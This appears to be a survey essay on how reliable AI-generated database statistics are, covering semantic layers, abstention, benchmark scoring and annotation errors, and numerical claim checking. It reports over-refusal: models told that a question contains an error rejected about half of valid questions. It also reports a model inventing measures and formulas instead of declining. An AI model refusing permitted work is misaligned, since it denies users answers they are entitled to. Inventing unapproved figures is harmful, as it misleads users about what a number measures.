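The improvement is large, but the test favoured the document. Many questions were designed to depend on conventions that the schema doesn't show, and an analyst who knew the dataset wrote the document. Rumiantsau and Fokeev also work for Cube, which sells semantic layers. Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong, in part because a model can fail to apply a definition it has been given.

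*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) gives the model the approved measures, joins and filters, and the limits on what the user may see. The model either writes a query or declines. Software then checks the query against the rules and sends any violations back to the model, which has up to three chances to correct them.

Pillai compared GROUND with three simpler systems that used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. One had only the schema, one retrieved descriptions of relevant tables and columns, and one had the approved definitions but no access limits or checks. The main experiment used 100 questions about invented car dealership data. Another used 40 questions about real vehicle complaints and safety records from a US government agency.

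| System | Correct values, invented data | Broke a rule, invented data | Correct values, real data | Broke a rule, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 0% | 79% | 65% | 78% |
| Retrieved descriptions | 0% | 54% | 62% | 68% |
| Definitions only | 50% | 40% | 68% | 33% |
| GROUND | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The two zeros for correct values are weak evidence about the model's ability, because a system given only the schema could not have inferred how the test defined "service revenue". That definition covered only closed orders from retail customers at active dealers, with a further condition on each item.

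The system with definitions only is a better comparison. On the invented data, it never left out a required filter or counted at the wrong level, while the schema-only system left out a filter on 78 percent of questions and counted at the wrong level on 15 percent. But the definitions-only system ignored the user's access limits on 35 percent of questions, and a sales manager allowed to see only one region's figures would have received the whole country's. Pillai concludes that definitions aren't enough and that software has to enforce the rules.

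The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the system with definitions only never received the access limits, and every system that received them also had the checks. GROUND needed to revise only 9 of the 82 queries in the main experiment, so telling the model the rules probably accounts for most of the improvement. Checks are still worth having, because protecting confidential data shouldn't depend on a model following a rule.

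GROUND's perfect record on rules is also partly due to the scoring, because Pillai used the same checks that GROUND had used to correct its queries. Its correct values on real data are stronger evidence, because Pillai wrote those reference queries by hand instead of generating them from the definitions, and GROUND still scored 97 percent when he ran the questions three more times. In the main experiment, GROUND used about five times as many tokens as the schema-only system.

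A further 40 questions were designed to make GROUND fail. Sixteen asked for measures that sound reasonable but had no approved definition, such as a "complaint severity index". Claude Opus 4.8 should have declined a question about year-over-year change, but it invented a growth formula in all three runs. It invented or changed a measure in 7.5 percent of its answers to the 40 questions. The checks can only compare a query with an approved definition, so when none existed, the model had to recognise that itself.

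Year-over-year change has a fairly standard formula, so many users would have been happy with that answer. An invented severity index would be much worse because nobody could say what it measured.

The definitions also didn't make every model more accurate. On the same difficult questions, GPT-5.2 got 60 percent of values right with GROUND and averaged 61 percent across the two systems without definitions. The older Llama 3.3 70B did worse with GROUND, at 25 percent compared with 32. Both models' queries followed the rules on filters and access every time, so a query can follow them and still return the wrong number.

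### Asking the user or declining to answer

Approved definitions can't settle what a user meant. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, proposes that a model should help work out the question but never produce the value. The model turns a vague request into a specific question, and the user confirms it. Fixed code then builds the query, and it always builds the same query for the same question. If the code has no query for that kind of question, the system declines to answer.

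Wu calls this *structural abstention*. The alternative, *statistical abstention*, is to generate an answer and then estimate whether it is good enough to show. Structural abstention doesn't need a confidence estimate, but a system that uses it rejects every question its designers didn't anticipate. Wu describes a system built on this pattern at Apple between 2021 and 2024 but gives no performance figures.

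The confirmation helps only if it states the choice that changes the answer. "You want the unemployment rate for regions A and B" fits both 7 and 4.6 percent. "You want the number of unemployed people in A and B as a share of their combined labour force" fits only 4.6 percent, but a user who has never thought about the difference may approve either wording.

Some questions have more than one correct query. For example, "hospitals with a maternity ward and a surgical ward with 20 beds" could mean that both wards need 20 beds or that only the surgical one does. If a system picks one reading and returns only a number, the user doesn't learn that there was another. AMBROSIA (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) is a benchmark for turning such ambiguous questions into database queries.

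Other questions have no correct query. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,800 valid questions and introduced a flaw into each by altering the question or, in some cases, the schema that came with it. Some became ambiguous or contradictory, some lacked necessary information, and others asked for something that SQL or the database couldn't provide. The researchers gave the original and flawed questions to 16 models with three different instructions. The table shows the averages across the models.

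| Instruction to the model | Flaws it recognised | Valid questions it wrote a query for |
|---|---|---|
| Write a query | 32% | 99% |
| The question may contain an error | 67% | 90% |
| The question contains an error | 93% | 52% |

With the plain instruction, even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised just under half of the flaws. Models also wrote queries for some questions even though their explanations pointed out the flaws. If the application shows only the resulting number, the user never sees that warning.

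In the last row, the instruction led the models to find nearly all the flaws but also to reject about half of the valid questions, so a high detection rate isn't enough. The mild warning worked much better, especially for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recognised 71 percent of the flaws and still wrote a query for 99.5 percent of the valid questions. A developer could add that sentence to a prompt with almost no effort. However, half of the questions in this test were flawed, so a service whose users mostly ask valid questions would gain less from the warning.

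### How the penalty decides which system is best

A test that counts only correct answers can't show whether a system was right to decline a question. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) scored systems on a set of questions, half answerable and half unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions asked for a column that didn't exist, while others required outside knowledge or involved a task that SQL can't do. In one example, a user asked for the average attendance *capacity* of some shows, but the database recorded only attendance. A system averaged attendance instead and returned 1,326.4.

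The scoring rule has a penalty, *c*, for wrong answers:

| | The system answers | The system declines |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 if correct, −*c* if wrong | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | −*c* | 1 |

With a penalty *c* of 10, one wrong answer cancels out ten correct ones. If the system knows that a question is answerable and has a probability *p* of getting it right, it scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average by answering and 0 by declining. Answering is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), which is about 91 percent for a penalty of 10. Kalai and colleagues' confidence thresholds follow the same logic.

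The average score, in percent, is the score without a penalty minus *c* times the percentage of wrong answers, so a system's score for any penalty can be calculated from the published results. The table shows scores for three systems on questions about flights, and for a system that always declines. Lee and colleagues published the scores for penalties of 0 and 10, and the others are calculated from these.

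| System | Wrong answers | *c* = 0 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens questions, then writes a query | 9.1% | **89** | 52 | −3 | −94 |
| Answers only if five attempts agree | 2.5% | 66 | **56** | 41 | 16 |
| Screens questions and checks queries | 0.3% | 55 | 53 | **51** | 48 |
| Always declines | 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |

In the table, the best system differs at each penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the system that answers most freely scores far higher than the others. Above a penalty of about 3.4, requiring five attempts to agree works better. Above about 5.3, the system that checks both questions and queries is best, and above about 14, it would be better to use no system.

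The careful system had a low error rate, but it answered only 9 percent of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 79 percent for the system that didn't check its queries. Almost all of the careful system's score came from declining the unanswerable half of the test. With fewer unanswerable questions, it would score much lower, and so would a system that always declines. A developer using these scores therefore needs to estimate how many of the users' questions the database can answer and how much harm a wrong number would do them.

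These systems used GPT-3.5 to write the queries, so a current model would probably answer more questions at the same error rate. Better confidence estimates would help too. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, adjusting the probabilities a model assigns to its own query worked better than asking the model to check itself. But even a strict threshold would let through a wrong query with a high confidence score.

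## What text-to-SQL benchmarks measure

Developers usually show how good a text-to-SQL system is by reporting its score on a public benchmark. The score is the share of questions for which the system's query returns the same result as a query that a person wrote in advance. In May 2026, the best system on Spider 2.0-Snow, a leading benchmark, scored about 90 percent. Many of the human-written queries contained mistakes, which is one reason this score doesn't mean that any one number from the system has a 90 percent chance of being right.

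### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark item consists of a question, a database and a *reference query*, which an annotator supplies as the correct translation of the question. Many items also include a note about something the database doesn't explain. *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from its benchmark, BIRD, in which the note is that only an account's owner can take out a loan. The system has to turn this into the filter `account.type = 'OWNER'`.

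Annotators sometimes start with SQL rather than a question. According to the slides *Spider 2.0* (Lei and Chen, 2025), that benchmark's annotators gathered existing SQL from sources such as official documentation and code repositories, rewrote it, and then wrote a question to go with it.

To score a system, a program runs its query and the reference query on the same database and compares the results. *Execution accuracy* is the share of questions for which they match:

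EX = (1/N) × Σ 1[R(Pᵢ) = R(Gᵢ)]

Here *N* is the number of questions, *Pᵢ* is the system's query for question *i*, *Gᵢ* is the reference query, and *R* is the result of running a query. The bracket is 1 if the two results are equal and 0 otherwise. A system whose results match the reference results on 410 of 500 questions has an execution accuracy of 82 percent.

Comparing the results of queries makes more sense than comparing their text, because people can write the same query in many ways. But *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that scoring programs differ in how they treat extra columns, row order and empty results when deciding whether two results are equal. A request for "a list of customers" could reasonably return names, identification numbers or both, yet most programs accept only the version in the reference answer.

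### A wrong query that passes and a right one that fails

Suppose the question is "How many hospitals have a surgical ward?" and the database has this table:

| ward_id | hospital | type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northside | Surgery |
| 2 | Northside | Maternity |
| 3 | Southside | Surgery |

The correct query counts each hospital once:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT hospital)
FROM wards
WHERE type = 'Surgery';
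```

A system leaves out DISTINCT and counts wards instead:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM wards
WHERE type = 'Surgery';
```

Both queries return 2, so the benchmark marks the system's query as correct. If Northside opened a second surgical ward, the correct query would still return 2, but the system's would return 3.

Now suppose the second surgical ward is already in the table and it was the annotator who forgot DISTINCT. The reference query returns 3, so the benchmark gives the point to a system that repeats the annotator's mistake and not to one that writes the correct query, which returns 2.

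Researchers can reduce coincidental matches by running the generated query and the reference query on several databases. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates test databases containing duplicates and missing values, which tend to expose differences between queries. However, adding test data doesn't correct errors in the reference query itself.

Wrong references may be the bigger problem. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) built two checks that work without a reference. One translates the query back into a question and compares it with the original, and the other tries the query on a small invented database. When they applied these checks to Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, they traced more than two thirds of a system's apparent failures to flaws in the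 benchmarks.

### From Spider to BIRD to Spider 2.0

Most early text-to-SQL benchmarks covered one subject each, so a system could learn a single database well. Spider, which Yale researchers released in 2018, tested systems on schemas they hadn't seen before, using databases on many subjects. Those databases were small and tidy compared with the ones in companies. GPT-4o later answered 86.6 percent of Spider's questions correctly.

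BIRD followed in 2023 with 12,751 questions about 95 databases. It kept real data in its original, often inconsistent format, and many questions required outside knowledge. ChatGPT scored about 40 percent in March 2023. By July 2024 the best system had reached 71.8 percent, below the 93 percent scored by a group of data engineers and database students.

Spider 2.0, released in 2024, made the databases much larger and the queries much longer. Its databases average 812 columns, and a correct answer often takes more than 100 lines of SQL, written in the version the database uses. GPT-4o solved only 10.1 percent of the tasks when the benchmark came out, according to its website, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. Another version, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 questions, all for databases on the cloud service Snowflake.

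### Current scores

*Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on BIRD's leaderboard was 82 percent in August 2026. Two months earlier, ITBear's *谷歌推出Gemini-SQL2模型* (2026) reported 80.04 percent for Google's Gemini-SQL2, a model specialised for text-to-SQL.

Zhu and colleagues tested general models on a set of BIRD questions with corrected reference queries. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s. A model they trained specifically for SQL scored above 93 percent when it wrote 16 queries per question and chose one that gave the most common result. This is higher than the human score on BIRD, but the human answers were scored against the original reference queries, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

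Native mini had the top score on Spider 2.0-Snow in May 2026, at 90.31 percent, followed by a system from AT&T and RelationalAI at 86.28 percent. Both are specialised systems, whose software controls the model's input, the number of attempts and the choice of query to submit. The leaderboard also lists general models in Spider-Agent, a basic agent provided by the benchmark's creators. The best of these scored 31 percent. Most of the general models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher, but the surrounding software accounts for much of the gap between the two groups. The table compares scores for the same model in different systems.

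| Model | In the basic agent | In a specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 63.8% (DSR-SQL) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.8% | 38.0% (ReFoRCE) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 61.4% (WindAgent) |
| o1-preview | 23.6% | 31.3% (ReFoRCE) |

A company that connects a general chatbot to its database therefore shouldn't expect a score near the top. Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* lists 50.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 46.7 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, both newer general models. Interfaze sells a competing model, which it ranks first. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for Spider 2.0-Snow because the questions in Spider 2.0-Lite cover three database systems.

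### An audit of the reference queries

To prevent mistakes, BIRD's annotators worked independently and an expert reviewed their results. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked whether errors remained by auditing 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD. They also audited all 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with a public reference query.

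The audit had three stages. First, an AI agent using OpenAI's o3 model examined every item, ran its own queries to test the reference, and reported any faults. Two of the four researchers then independently checked each flagged item, and all four discussed any disagreements. Finally, the researchers looked for similar faults in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added faults that experts at Arcwise had found in an earlier review.

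They found faults in 263 of the BIRD items (52.8 percent) and 76 of the Spider 2.0-Snow items (62.8 percent). The Arcwise review had found 161 in BIRD. The table shows how many items had each type of fault, and some had more than one.

| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the wording of the question | 77 (29%) | 37 (49%) |
| The query misinterprets the data or the schema | 152 (58%) | 44 (58%) |
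| The item relies on wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 (11%) | 9 (12%) |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 (30%) | 18 (24%) |

The reference query for one Spider 2.0-Snow question does not match the question's wording. The question asked for a daily weather summary within 5 kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The Snowflake function used in the query expects longitude first, but the annotator put latitude first, so the query looked for weather in north-western Ukraine. In four other questions, the reference query ended a date range at midnight at the start of its last day, which left out nearly all of that day's records.

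Misinterpreting the data was the most common fault in both benchmarks. In one BIRD database, an event can have several rows in the budget table, but some reference queries didn't add them up. Another database has a column that distinguishes schools from school districts. The annotators had labelled it "unuseful", and reference queries about schools didn't use it.

One BIRD question contains an error about its subject matter. It asks which state special school had the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. In the accompanying note, grades 1 to 12 "means K-12", but the K stands for kindergarten. The reference query ranks the schools by a total that includes kindergarten pupils, so it answers a different question. The benchmark is meant to detect this kind of silent error in the systems it tests.

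Some questions were ambiguous about which data they referred to, such as one about a "doctor's diagnosis" when two tables have a diagnosis column. Others were ambiguous about the format. For seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions, an answer counted as correct only if the query removed quotation marks from the text, a requirement the questions didn't mention.

The two percentages include ambiguous questions whose reference query fits one sensible reading, and faulty queries that return the right result by luck, so they are not the share of reference answers that were wrong. The judgement also isn't exact. In an earlier version of the paper, Jin and colleagues put the figure for Spider 2.0-Snow at 66.1 percent. The audit probably also missed some faults, because people didn't review every item that the agent had passed, and the agent had overlooked 23 of the 161 faulty items in the Arcwise review.

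People matched the reference on 93 percent of BIRD questions, which is hard to reconcile with faults in half of the items. This suggests either that many faults don't change the result or that the people made the same mistakes as the annotators.

### How corrections changed the ranking

Jin and colleagues then drew a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that had faults. They changed the reference query in 41 of them and the question in 19. In six cases they also changed the data so that a wrong query would no longer match the correct result by coincidence. For example, one database stored lap times as text, and sorting text puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes. The original data didn't expose this mistake, so they added a lap of just over 11 minutes.

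They took the 16 open-source systems on BIRD's leaderboard that they could reproduce and ran each one on both versions of the 100 questions. Twelve scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. The table shows five of the largest changes in rank.

| System | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
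| GSR | 4 | 13 |

CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent. For 12 of the questions it gained, only the reference query had changed, and in 11 of those cases CHESS's original query matched the correction. The most common mistake in these references was a count without DISTINCT, as in the hospital example. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56 to 52 percent, partly because it had left out DISTINCT in the same places as the annotators and no longer got credit for those queries.

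Training can teach a model to make such mistakes. Zhu and colleagues audited about 2,500 examples from BIRD's separate training set and found that 52.1 percent had a wrong reference query. A model trained on these examples is rewarded for reproducing the annotators' errors, and a benchmark with similar errors may then count them as correct.

Large changes in rank are less significant than they seem because the original scores were close together. Only about four questions separated CHESS in seventh place from MAC-SQL in fourteenth. The changes in score are more significant, since a gain of 19 questions out of 100 is far more than most developers claim for a new method.

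The researchers also compared rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was reasonably representative. Its correlation with the ranking on the corrected questions was only 0.32. With 16 systems, a correlation that low could have arisen by chance even if the rankings were unrelated. The original leaderboard was therefore weak evidence of which of these systems was best.

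### What a score of 90 percent shows

The audit used the 20 August 2025 version of Spider 2.0-Snow's reference queries. The benchmark's creators updated the queries on 29 October, so the 62.8 percent doesn't apply to the version used for the 90 percent score. XLANG Lab reports that it also fixed a problem with the scoring program and updated the affected scores.

If every fault in the audited version had changed the result, a system that always answered correctly would have matched the reference on only 37 percent of the public items. A score of 90 percent could therefore mean that the update repaired most of the faults, that many of them never affected the result, or that developers adapted their systems to the benchmark's remaining quirks. Readers can't tell from the leaderboard which of these explanations apply, but repeating the audit on the current version would help.

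Since December 2024, anyone has been able to download all the questions and reference answers for self-testing. A developer can see which of their system's answers don't match, work out why and change the system, without copying any answers into it. For instance, a team that notices the missing quotation marks can make its system remove them. This would raise the score, but it could make the system worse for a user who wants the text as it appears in the database.

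Models may also have memorized public questions from their training data. Brown (2026), in *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, gave models the first 60 percent of a Spider question and asked them to complete it. The model that had memorized the most produced completions with an average similarity of 0.89 to the real wording, where 1 is identical. On unpublished questions, the average across all models was 0.06. This doesn't prove that models memorized the answers too, but Spider's reference queries have been public for as long as its questions.

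The best specialised systems now seem able to write long, complicated queries for large databases, which no system could do reliably in 2024. The exact figure is much less certain, as is a difference of a few points between two systems.

### Tests with conversations, changing data and whole analyses

Newer benchmarks address some of these weaknesses. BIRD Team's *LiveSQLBench* (2025) adds new databases and questions over time and keeps part of each release hidden until the next one replaces it, so developers can't tune a system to the current test. In its largest version, the business rules can also change between releases. A model that has memorized an old definition of a measure would then get the wrong answer, much like one that has memorized a GDP figure from before a revision.

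In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent, had the best score across 870 LiveSQLBench tasks, at 41.6 percent. Stronger models have come out since. The benchmark also tests more than looking up statistics. In the first release, a third of the tasks involved managing a database, such as changing its records, and failing those doesn't mean a model would report a wrong number.

BIRD Team's *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) adds conversation. Each task begins with an ambiguous request, which the system must clarify with a user simulated by another language model before it can write the right query. The user then asks a follow-up question. In one mode the conversation follows a fixed course, and in the other the system chooses when to ask the user and when to explore the database. The later conference paper, *BIRD-INTERACT*, reports that GPT-5 completed 8.67 percent of 600 tasks in the fixed mode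 and 17 percent in the freer one. GPT-5 is more than a year old, but scores this low suggest that clarifying an ambiguous request was much harder for it than writing SQL from a clear one.

Brown, who works for the database company ClickHouse, tested 28 models on whole analysis tasks. The 201 questions were ones that employees had asked the company's internal assistant. The models had to find the relevant tables themselves in an artificial copy of the company's data, which had 865 columns, and could run multiple queries, up to a limit. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 76.6 percent.

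For every model with a substantial number of failures, 53 to 82 percent of those failures came from a wrong plan, such as calculating the wrong thing. Almost none of the failures across all models were queries that wouldn't run. These models were much newer than those in the earlier studies of silent errors, but they had the same problem.

In Brown's test, three models from different companies answered each question, and an answer that at least two of them agreed on became the reference. No person checked these answers. Brown acknowledges that the models could agree on a wrong answer and that nobody knows how often they did. Brown also dropped 39 questions on which all three disagreed, which were probably among the hardest. The 76.6 percent is therefore best understood as agreement with other strong models on questions that such models tend to answer alike.

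### The chance that one number is right

A benchmark score is an average over a mix of questions. Suppose a system answers 98 percent of simple lookups correctly and 60 percent of questions that combine several tables. It would score about 90 percent on a benchmark with 80 lookups and 20 harder questions, but an analyst who asked only the harder questions would get a wrong answer 40 percent of the time.

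Benchmarks also tend to give a system more help than users do. In 2024, an IBM system scored 67.9 percent on BIRD with the notes that explain the data and 57.1 percent without them. A system also gets no credit under ordinary execution accuracy for declining a question the database can't answer.

The faults in the benchmarks make it hard to tell whether a score is too high or too low, because coincidental matches raise it and wrong references usually lower it. In the test of 16 systems, corrections raised most scores, so those systems were generally better than they had appeared. That may not be true of a system whose developers tuned it to the faulty references.

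Execution accuracy also treats all mismatches alike. If the correct unemployment rate is 4.6 percent, answers of 4.7 percent and 46 percent both count as wrong. The metric covers only the query result, so a system gets full credit even if the database is out of date or a model later misquotes the number.

Even consistent 90 percent accuracy would leave many errors in a longer document. If each of ten statistics independently had a 90 percent chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 35 percent of the time.

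An organisation can get a more useful estimate of a system's accuracy by testing it on questions from its own users, with reference answers that an expert has checked. If the system got 180 of 200 such questions right, its accuracy on similar questions would probably be between 85 and 93 percent. That range describes the questions as a group, so a user who wants to know whether a particular number is right still has to check the query and the records behind it.

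## Checking a written claim against a table

Checking can also start from a sentence in which a person or a model has already stated a number. The system has to find the relevant data and decide whether they support the sentence, refute it or leave it undecided. As in text-to-SQL, the system has to turn words into a calculation, but the sentence was written for human readers and often leaves out details that the calculation needs.

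### Four steps from a sentence to a verdict

The first step in checking a claim such as "turnout rose 20 percent, from 50 to 60 percent" is to detect that it is numerical. V, Anand and colleagues (2024) did this in *QuanTemp* for claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Their software looked for numbers and the nouns attached to them, with extra rules to ignore phrases such as "the one and only" and names such as "Covid-19". It was correct on 95 percent of a sample of 1,000 claims. They also found that 36 percent of the claims worth checking in US presidential debates involved quantities.

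The second step is to find the data. The sentence doesn't name the place or the elections, or specify what turnout is a share of. Turnout among registered voters is usually higher than turnout among all adults, so a table with the wrong definition could refute a true claim. Suppose the system finds the right table, called "elections":

| year | turnout |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 50 |
| 2024 | 60 |

The third step is to translate the claim into a calculation, and here "rose 20 percent" has two possible readings:

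```sql
SELECT b.turnout - a.turnout AS points,
       100.0 * (b.turnout - a.turnout) / a.turnout AS percent
FROM elections a
JOIN elections b ON a.year = 2020 AND b.year = 2024;
```

The query returns 10 and 20. Turnout rose by 10 percentage points, the difference between the two shares, which is 20 percent of its earlier level. The claim is therefore true as a relative change but false as percentage points. A checker that calculates only the difference will reject a true sentence, and one that ignores the distinction will accept "turnout rose 20 percentage points". The shorter "turnout up 20 percent" is still true, but some readers will take it to mean a rise from 50 to 70. The checker should show the calculation as well as the verdict, because "supported" alone doesn't correct that misreading.

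The last step is to compare the result with the claim, which requires a *tolerance*, the largest difference that still counts as a match. If turnout rose from 50.4 to 59.6 percent, the increase was 18.3 percent, but a writer who used the rounded figures in the sentence, 50 and 60, would honestly calculate 20 percent.

One reasonable rule is to round the calculated value to the precision of the claim. A fixed margin is riskier. A margin of 5 percent around the Philippines' 2024 growth rate of 5.7 would accept anything from about 5.4 to 6.0. That includes the outdated figure of 5.6 and the 2023 figure of 5.5, so the tolerance would hide a wrong year. (Matching the digits in an answer to a record that a system has just retrieved is a simpler, mechanical job.)

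Some systems apply a tolerance to the whole claim. In *NGU_Research at CheckThat2025*, Abdallah, Fekry and El-Beltagy (2025) had a model turn the claim into a question, retrieve 15 passages and answer the question from them. Another model compared the answer with the claim and marked the claim true if the answer confirmed at least 75 percent of it. Under that rule, a claim with four figures could pass with one of them wrong.

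### What the benchmarks ask for

Early systems checked simpler sentences. *Identification and verification of simple claims about statistical properties* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2015) compared claims about 16 properties of places, such as population, with Freebase, a public database of facts. According to V and colleagues, one stored fact was enough to check such a claim, without calculating a change or ratio. AggChecker, a later tool for articles that summarise a dataset, translated each claim into candidate SQL queries and marked figures that seemed not to match the data.

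Later benchmarks differ in who wrote the claims and how much of the work they leave to the system. The table gives the sizes that V and colleagues list.

| Benchmark | Source of the claims | Claims | Labels | What the system receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact | Wikipedia tables | 92,283 | True, false | The right table |
| FEVEROUS | Wikipedia text and tables | 87,026 | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Wikipedia, to search |
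| SciTab | Computer science papers | 1,225 | Supported, refuted, not enough information | The right table |
| QuanTemp | 45 fact-checking organisations | 15,514 | True, false, conflicting | 423,320 web excerpts, to search |

TabFact and SciTab don't test whether a system can find the right table, because they supply it. TabFact also has no label for a claim that the table neither supports nor refutes. FEVEROUS does require the system to search for evidence, but only about 10 percent of its claims need numerical reasoning, so a good score is weak evidence that a system can check numerical claims.

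QuanTemp is the closest to real fact-checking. Its third label, "conflicting", is for claims that are partly right, not claims with too little evidence. The label often depends on editorial judgement. Abdallah and colleagues describe how fact-checkers' verdicts of "barely true", "half true" and "mostly true" became false, conflicting and true, respectively. A table of statistics can't settle whether a claim is barely true or half true, so part of any system's error on QuanTemp comes from these editorial judgements rather than from the numbers.

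### Scores on single tables

*Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) reports a best result of 94.3 percent on TabFact. In the system, also called Thucy, a lead model plans the check and calls on three other models, which survey the available databases, answer questions about the schema, and write and run SQL. Thucy returns its queries with the verdict, so a person who knows SQL can rerun or change them.

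The best earlier system scored 88.7 percent, and most others scored between 81 and 87. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Thucy's lead model was GPT-5 and the earlier systems used older models. Theologitis and Suciu replaced the three helpers with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that some of the earlier systems had used, and Thucy's score fell only to 93.7 percent. But GPT-5 still planned the checks and gave the verdicts, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of the stronger model.

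TabFact's tables are small enough for a model to read in full, so the dataset is a poor test of whether a program is necessary. Reading two rows of turnout figures works as well as querying them, but a program's advantage should grow with the size of the table, because a correct query adds up 500 rows as reliably as two.

### Real claims are much harder

Scores on fact-checkers' claims are far lower. Researchers usually report *macro-F1*. For each label, F1 combines *precision*, the share of claims given that label that actually have it, with *recall*, the share of claims with that label that the system finds. Macro-F1 averages these F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On QuanTemp, a system that called every claim false would have a macro-F1 of 24.2 out of 100, although 58 percent of the claims are false.

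The best system in the original study scored 58.3. It was a small model that other researchers had trained on financial arithmetic and that V and colleagues then trained on their claims. GPT-4 scored 36.5 with a few examples in its prompt.

Splitting each claim into questions before searching also helped. When a second small model with no special training in arithmetic judged the evidence, the score rose from 52.5 to 57.1. The gain was largest for comparisons, such as a claim that one quantity is 20 times another. A search for the whole sentence may find a page about one quantity and nothing about the other.

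Most of this second model's errors remained, though, even when the researchers trained and tested it on the fact-checkers' own explanations, which were about as good as the evidence could be. With that evidence, it scored 62.9.

The CheckThat! Lab, an annual competition in automated fact-checking, set the same task in 2025. Teams received up to 100 passages per claim and could also search the whole collection. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten teams entered the English contest and that the best, LIS, scored 59.5. Only LIS beat the best system from the original study, and the difference was not statistically significant.

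LIS also won in Spanish, with 50.3, and in Arabic, with 96.2. The Arabic claims had only two labels, true and false, because conflicting claims were too rare to include. This can't fully explain LIS's high Arabic score, since the other three teams scored between 36 and 64 on the same claims. V and colleagues credit LIS's better search and its training of the model that gave the verdicts. The model may also have learned differences in how people write true and false claims, which would help it in the contest but not with new kinds of claim.

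In 2026 the organisers changed the task. According to CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2* (2026), systems receive a claim, the evidence and several chains of reasoning written by a language model. They rank the chains by how useful they are for reaching the right verdict, then give their own verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 59.0 in English for the better of its systems. That system handled half-truths poorly, with an F1 of only 12.7 for conflicting claims, which implies an average of about 82 for true and false ones.

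Splitting claims into parts lowered this system's score from 59.0 to 55.8, whereas it had raised the score in the 2024 study. The difference may be that the 2024 study used the parts to search for evidence, while this task supplied the evidence. The training method may also have lowered the score, because it gave each part the same label as the whole claim. If "turnout rose 20 percentage points, from 50 to 60 percent" is labeled false, the model also learns to reject "turnout was 60 percent", which is true.

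These scores probably understate what the strongest current models could do, since LIS gave its verdicts with a 24-billion-parameter model and Sinha and Shrestha used one with 7 billion. But more reasoning might not help. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues found that reasoning models also misread numerical details and could lose track while combining pieces of evidence.

### Checking claims against whole databases

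A table that seems to match a claim may cover only part of it. In August 2025, for example, President Trump said that Washington had 41 homicides per 100,000 people, more than anywhere else he could find. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as a claim that someone could check against the city police's crime file. The file would supply the number of homicides, but the rate also needs a population figure, and the ranking needs data for other cities.

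ClaimDB tests how well systems check claims that depend on far more data than a model can read. It has 53,368 claims about 80 databases from BIRD, the text-to-SQL benchmark. The average database has 4.6 million records, or about 110 million tokens as text, while the largest inputs models accept are 1 to 2 million tokens. A system therefore has to write programs to do the counting, averaging and sorting.

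To build the benchmark, the researchers kept BIRD questions whose queries combine a lot of data, ran the queries, and had GPT-5 write claims that the results supported or contradicted. GPT-5 also wrote claims that the database couldn't settle, such as opinions, what-if statements and statements about things the database doesn't record. Three models from other companies then reviewed every claim, and any claim that drew even one objection was removed, about 14 percent in all.

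Each of the 30 models had a tool for running SQL and could make up to 20 calls per claim. The test had equal numbers of each of the three labels, so guessing would score 33 percent. Seventeen models scored below 55 percent. The table shows the share of each kind of claim that the three best models labelled correctly.

| Model | All claims | Supported | Contradicted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
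| GPT-5 mini | 82.7% | 75.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 79.6% | 95.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 79.9% | 93.4% | 67.3% |

Without the database, GPT-5 mini scored 36.7 percent, so it wasn't answering from memory. All three are small, cheap models from 2025, and today's best models would probably do better.

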